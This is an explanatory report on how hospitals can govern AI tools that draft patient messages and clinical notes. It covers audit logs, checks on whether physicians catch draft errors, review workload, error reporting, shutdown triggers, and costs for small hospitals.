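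Palmieri and colleagues still expect the guidance to affect liability, because courts consider recommendations from reputable organisations when they decide what reasonable care requires. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, the physician could cite it to argue that monitoring the tool was the hospital's job, and the family could cite it against the hospital if it did no monitoring. This puts a hospital that can't afford to comply in a difficult position, though courts may take its resources into account.

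The AMA developed its toolkit with the consulting and law firm Manatt Health. Henry (2025), in *8 steps to position your health system for AI success*, lists the steps:

1. Establish executive accountability and a governance structure.
2. Form a working group on priorities, processes and policies.
3. Assess current AI use and set priorities.
4. Develop AI policies.
5. Define how to handle requests and evaluate vendors.
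6. Update standard planning and implementation procedures.
7. Establish oversight and monitoring.
8. Prepare the organisation for new tools.

The Joint Commission and CHAI include clinical documentation and patient communication in the scope of their guidance. They want frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, but say that hospitals can check tools for administrative or documentation tasks "periodically". Periodic checks seem too infrequent for an AI scribe, since the next physician may base a decision on its note. The two organisations also don't say how long a physician should spend on a draft or what share of errors reviewers should catch.

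The AMA is stricter about monitoring. In *Governance for AI* (2025), it tells hospitals to monitor every AI tool regardless of risk and asks how they will check documentation tools for hallucinations. It is less careful about messages to patients. Its toolkit lists patient-facing communications alongside marketing materials and project outlines as examples of permitted uses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. A hospital that adopts this wording should distinguish a leaflet about flu vaccines from a reply about a child's symptoms.

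### What the audit log should record

An audit log is a stored record of what the AI proposed, what the reviewer changed and who approved it. For the reply about the child, a useful entry might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What it helps the hospital find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Parent's message, child's age and allergies | Whether the model lacked a necessary fact |
| Model version | Model and standing instructions in use that day | Which other patients received drafts from the same version |
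| Original draft | Stomach bug, rest, small sips of water | Whether the error came from the software |
| Edits | Warmer opening sentence, advice unchanged | Whether the physician changed the clinical content |
| Viewing time | 22 seconds, chart not opened | Whether the physician could have checked it properly |
| Approver | Physician's name, time and 60 messages waiting | Who signed, and under what workload |

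*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* makes a similar recommendation and also recommends documenting the clinician's own interpretation when the AI's output materially affects care. The aim is to let someone reconstruct the decision later without making clinicians document everything in self-defence. Much of this is practical, since Stanford's system already kept both drafts and final replies.

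A 100-word draft takes about 25 seconds to read, so a physician who approves it in five seconds can't have read it all. Two minutes on the screen is only weak evidence of reading, because a phone call may have interrupted the physician. The log should record whether the physician opened the chart, as well as viewing time.

Henry (2025), in *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs*, reports that the AMA wants each organisation to decide how long to keep AI-generated information and visit recordings. The safest rule is to keep the log of AI drafts for as long as the medical record. An injured child's family may have years to sue, and if the hospital has deleted the original draft, nobody can tell whether the physician or the software wrote the bad advice.

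### What a low edit rate means

Hospitals can easily measure how much physicians change AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, which measures how much the final text differs from the draft, among the common metrics. But a low edit distance may mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) raises the general question of when records from a system's ordinary use can support claims about its quality.

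The amount of editing also shows little about what physicians changed. Hu and colleagues note that physicians in the San Diego trial kept the pleasantries from AI drafts but changed the substance. The physician in the child's case did the opposite, and both kinds of edit could produce the same edit rate.

Rechecking a sample of sent replies can show whether physicians are approving drafts because the drafts are good or because the review is careless. An expert other than the physician who approved the reply reads the patient's message and chart, decides what a safe answer must contain, and only then compares the original draft and the sent reply with that answer. A second expert should recheck any reply that the first considers harmful, because physicians often disagree.

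Suppose physicians send 85% of drafts unchanged, and experts recheck 500 chosen at random. Here are two possible results:

| | Good drafts | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent unchanged | 85% | 85% |
| Original drafts with a harmful error | 4 of 500 | 30 of 500 |
| Sent replies that still contain it | 1 | 24 |
| Catch rate in the sample | 75% | 20% |

In the second case, the true catch rate is probably between 8% and 39%, so the hospital should act. In the first case, patients are fairly safe, but with only four errors to judge from, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A hospital with good drafts therefore still needs to plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention.

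Rechecking 500 drafts at four minutes each takes about 33 hours. The hospital could add a smaller sample of replies that physicians approved within a few seconds, but it should report those results separately, because including them in the main results would make review look worse than it usually is.

The experts need access to the chart. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, two primary care physicians rechecked 201 drafts from the Ohio State pilot with only the patients' messages for context. The messages were enough to judge how well the drafts communicated, but not to notice that one conflicted with a recent test result.

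### Workload and the authority to refuse

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Pan, Liu and Liu treat physicians' workload as a condition of patient safety, whereas hospitals often treat a physician's inbox as a staffing problem. They argue that checking AI output uses up attention that physicians need for their own clinical reasoning. Their framework also covers physicians' authority over decisions and the organisation's responsibility for safety.

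To limit the workload, the hospital decides how thorough each check should be based on the possible harm, how urgent and reversible the action is, how uncertain the answer is, and whether bias could affect it. The physician only looks briefly at a reply about an appointment, but must reason independently about a reply on new symptoms and record a specific judgement. The riskiest cases also go to a second reviewer.

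The framework also sorts tasks into four levels. AI may draft a visit note if a clinician checks it for errors and omissions. It may suggest diagnoses if a physician reasons independently and explicitly accepts, changes or rejects them. Routine reminders can go out under fixed rules. Only the physician may make final diagnoses, set chemotherapy doses or decide to withhold urgent care.

The reply about the child shows why the hospital should classify drafts by their effect. It reads like the low-risk documents at the first level, but telling a parent to keep a child with ketoacidosis at home amounts to withholding urgent care.

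Physicians can exercise this authority only if refusing a draft is practical. They should be able to hide the drafts and write their own replies, and the hospital shouldn't set productivity targets that assume they accept the drafts. Pan and colleagues include appropriate rates of overriding or declining AI advice among the measures a hospital should monitor. A physician who rejects many drafts may be treating a group of patients the tool handles badly.

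Review also needs protected time. Each reply took two and a half minutes in Groningen, and at that rate 40 replies a day take 100 minutes. If the schedule doesn't include this time, physicians have to do the work between appointments or at home. Pan and colleagues suggest reinvesting the time AI saves in complex cases, training and skill practice, but message drafts have saved so little that there may be nothing to reinvest. The hospital should therefore budget for review time before launch.

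The Joint Commission guidance and the AMA toolkit call for staff training. Pan and colleagues also recommend practice in checking uncertain output and, for high-risk work, exercises that preserve clinicians' skills. Those exercises could include answering some simulated portal messages without an AI draft.

Nobody has tested the whole framework. The paper proposing it acknowledges that extra checks could slow care and tire physicians with alerts. A hospital should therefore try it in one clinic first and measure whether it helps.

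### Reporting errors without blame

Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often don't know AI was used in their care and so can't report it. This is more likely in California, where patients don't have to be told about the AI if a physician has reviewed the content. Hospital staff may not know either. For example, an intensive care nurse treating the child would see a bad reply signed by a physician and might not realise that AI had drafted it.

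Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone flags an event, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. They record the severity, cause and remedy, including for near misses. A hospital could also have its reporting system automatically search the audit log for AI drafts.

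Pan and colleagues recommend classifying errors by cause, without punishing the person who reports them. Causes include poor screen design, human factors, workflow problems and faulty model output. All four may have contributed to the child's case: the screen showed the draft too early, the physician trusted it, the queue was too long, and the model's urgency rating was wrong. A physician who expects punishment may not report a near miss, and the hospital then loses the chance to learn from an error that harmed nobody. Protection for honest mistakes doesn't have to cover someone who repeatedly approves drafts without reading them. Joyce and colleagues would let a hospital retrain users or, for serious misuse, remove their access.

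After the child's case, the safety team should search for other replies from the same model version to messages that mention vomiting, thirst or fast breathing. If it finds 40, a clinician can recheck them that day and phone any family that received unsafe advice. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring abilities that several tools share. If the hospital's triage software uses the same model, the team should check whether that software also misjudges urgency.

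The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend reporting the case confidentially to an independent body, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization, so that other hospitals can learn from it.

### The power to switch a tool off

Joyce and colleagues recommend agreeing on safety limits before launching a tool and planning how staff will work without it. Pan and colleagues don't say when a hospital should switch a tool off. For drafted replies, reasonable triggers would be serious harm linked to a draft, an unannounced change of model, or too many harmful errors in a monthly sample.

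One senior physician should be able to suspend the tool at any hour without waiting for the committee. Restarting it should require the committee's approval and evidence that the problem is fixed. Suspending message drafts does little damage, since physicians can go back to writing their own short replies. An ambient scribe is harder to switch off if clinicians have booked extra patients because of it.

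*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that change over time and that users can't monitor properly. Approval would expire after a short period, and the system would then need testing again. A yearly expiry date would suit drafting tools in general, because someone would have to make a case for keeping them. The committee could then let a safe tool lapse if it doesn't save time or make the work feel easier for physicians.

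### What health systems report

There is much more published evidence on whether hospitals have AI governance than on whether it prevents harm. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of American health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of their AI tools. Many committees are therefore probably responsible for AI tools they don't know their hospitals use.

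Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. That research covered AI and predictive models in general, so the figures for drafting tools could be quite different.

The results for drafting tools come mainly from pilots, such as the scribe pilot at UC Davis and the Groningen study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues. Both show that a hospital can collect useful data within months, but neither measured the share of draft errors that physicians caught.

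Duke has one of the more fully described programmes. Its dashboards track safety events by severity, tool and location, but the paper by Joyce and colleagues gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the system found. Divakaran (2026) writes in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* that institutions with formal committees reported clearer accountability and earlier detection of risks. These are self-reports, and well-run hospitals may be more likely to set up committees in the first place. The review *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found 19 governance frameworks, but only six of its source documents came from primary studies.

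### Whether small hospitals can afford it

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, and many can't do their own bias audits. The Joint Commission's certification doesn't prescribe who sits on the committee because, as one of its executives told Healthcare Dive, the chief operating officer in some hospitals also fixes the boiler and draws blood. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, points its members to free CHAI templates and checklists.

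The AMA's suggested monitoring team is also fairly small. It should include at least a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool, and an administrative leader (Henry, 2025, *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What's next?*). A small hospital could share the statistician with nearby hospitals.

Rechecking 50 drafts a month at four minutes each would take a physician about three hours and 20 minutes and cost $600 at the earlier rate of $3 a minute. If 1.6% of drafts are harmful, a year's sample would contain about ten harmful errors, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Ten hospitals using the same software could pool their results and get a much better estimate. The American College of Radiology already does something similar for certain AI tools, collecting data from many sites and reporting back to each one.

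Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of organisations should each repeat the same evaluation, when hospitals rely on state agencies to license physicians. A central laboratory could measure how often a model writes a dangerous draft, which would spare small hospitals the most technical work. But it couldn't measure whether a particular hospital's physicians, with their own queues and schedules, catch those errors. A hospital that lacks the resources to measure this itself could limit the tool to appointment messages, where missed errors do much less harm.

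### Whether committees delay useful tools

Slow approval has drawbacks, and IHI's *AI Governance* warns against evaluating tools too much as well as too little. The earlier cost figures give a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. A reviewed reply cost $2.40 less than one the physician wrote alone with the better drafts, and $16.50 more with the worse ones.

If 20 physicians each handle 40 replies a day, they handle 16,000 in a month of 20 working days. A month's delay would forgo about $38,000 of benefit from the good tool but avoid about $264,000 of loss from the bad one. A month of testing that reliably exposed a bad tool would therefore be worthwhile if the tool had more than about a one-in-eight chance of being bad. A second month would be much harder to justify unless the first had left a specific doubt.

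A committee that meets four times a year could easily delay a proposal by three months without learning anything. The hospital can avoid most of that wait by sending low-risk proposals through a short review, as Bryan Health's triage allows, and by running the local test while the lawyers negotiate the contract.
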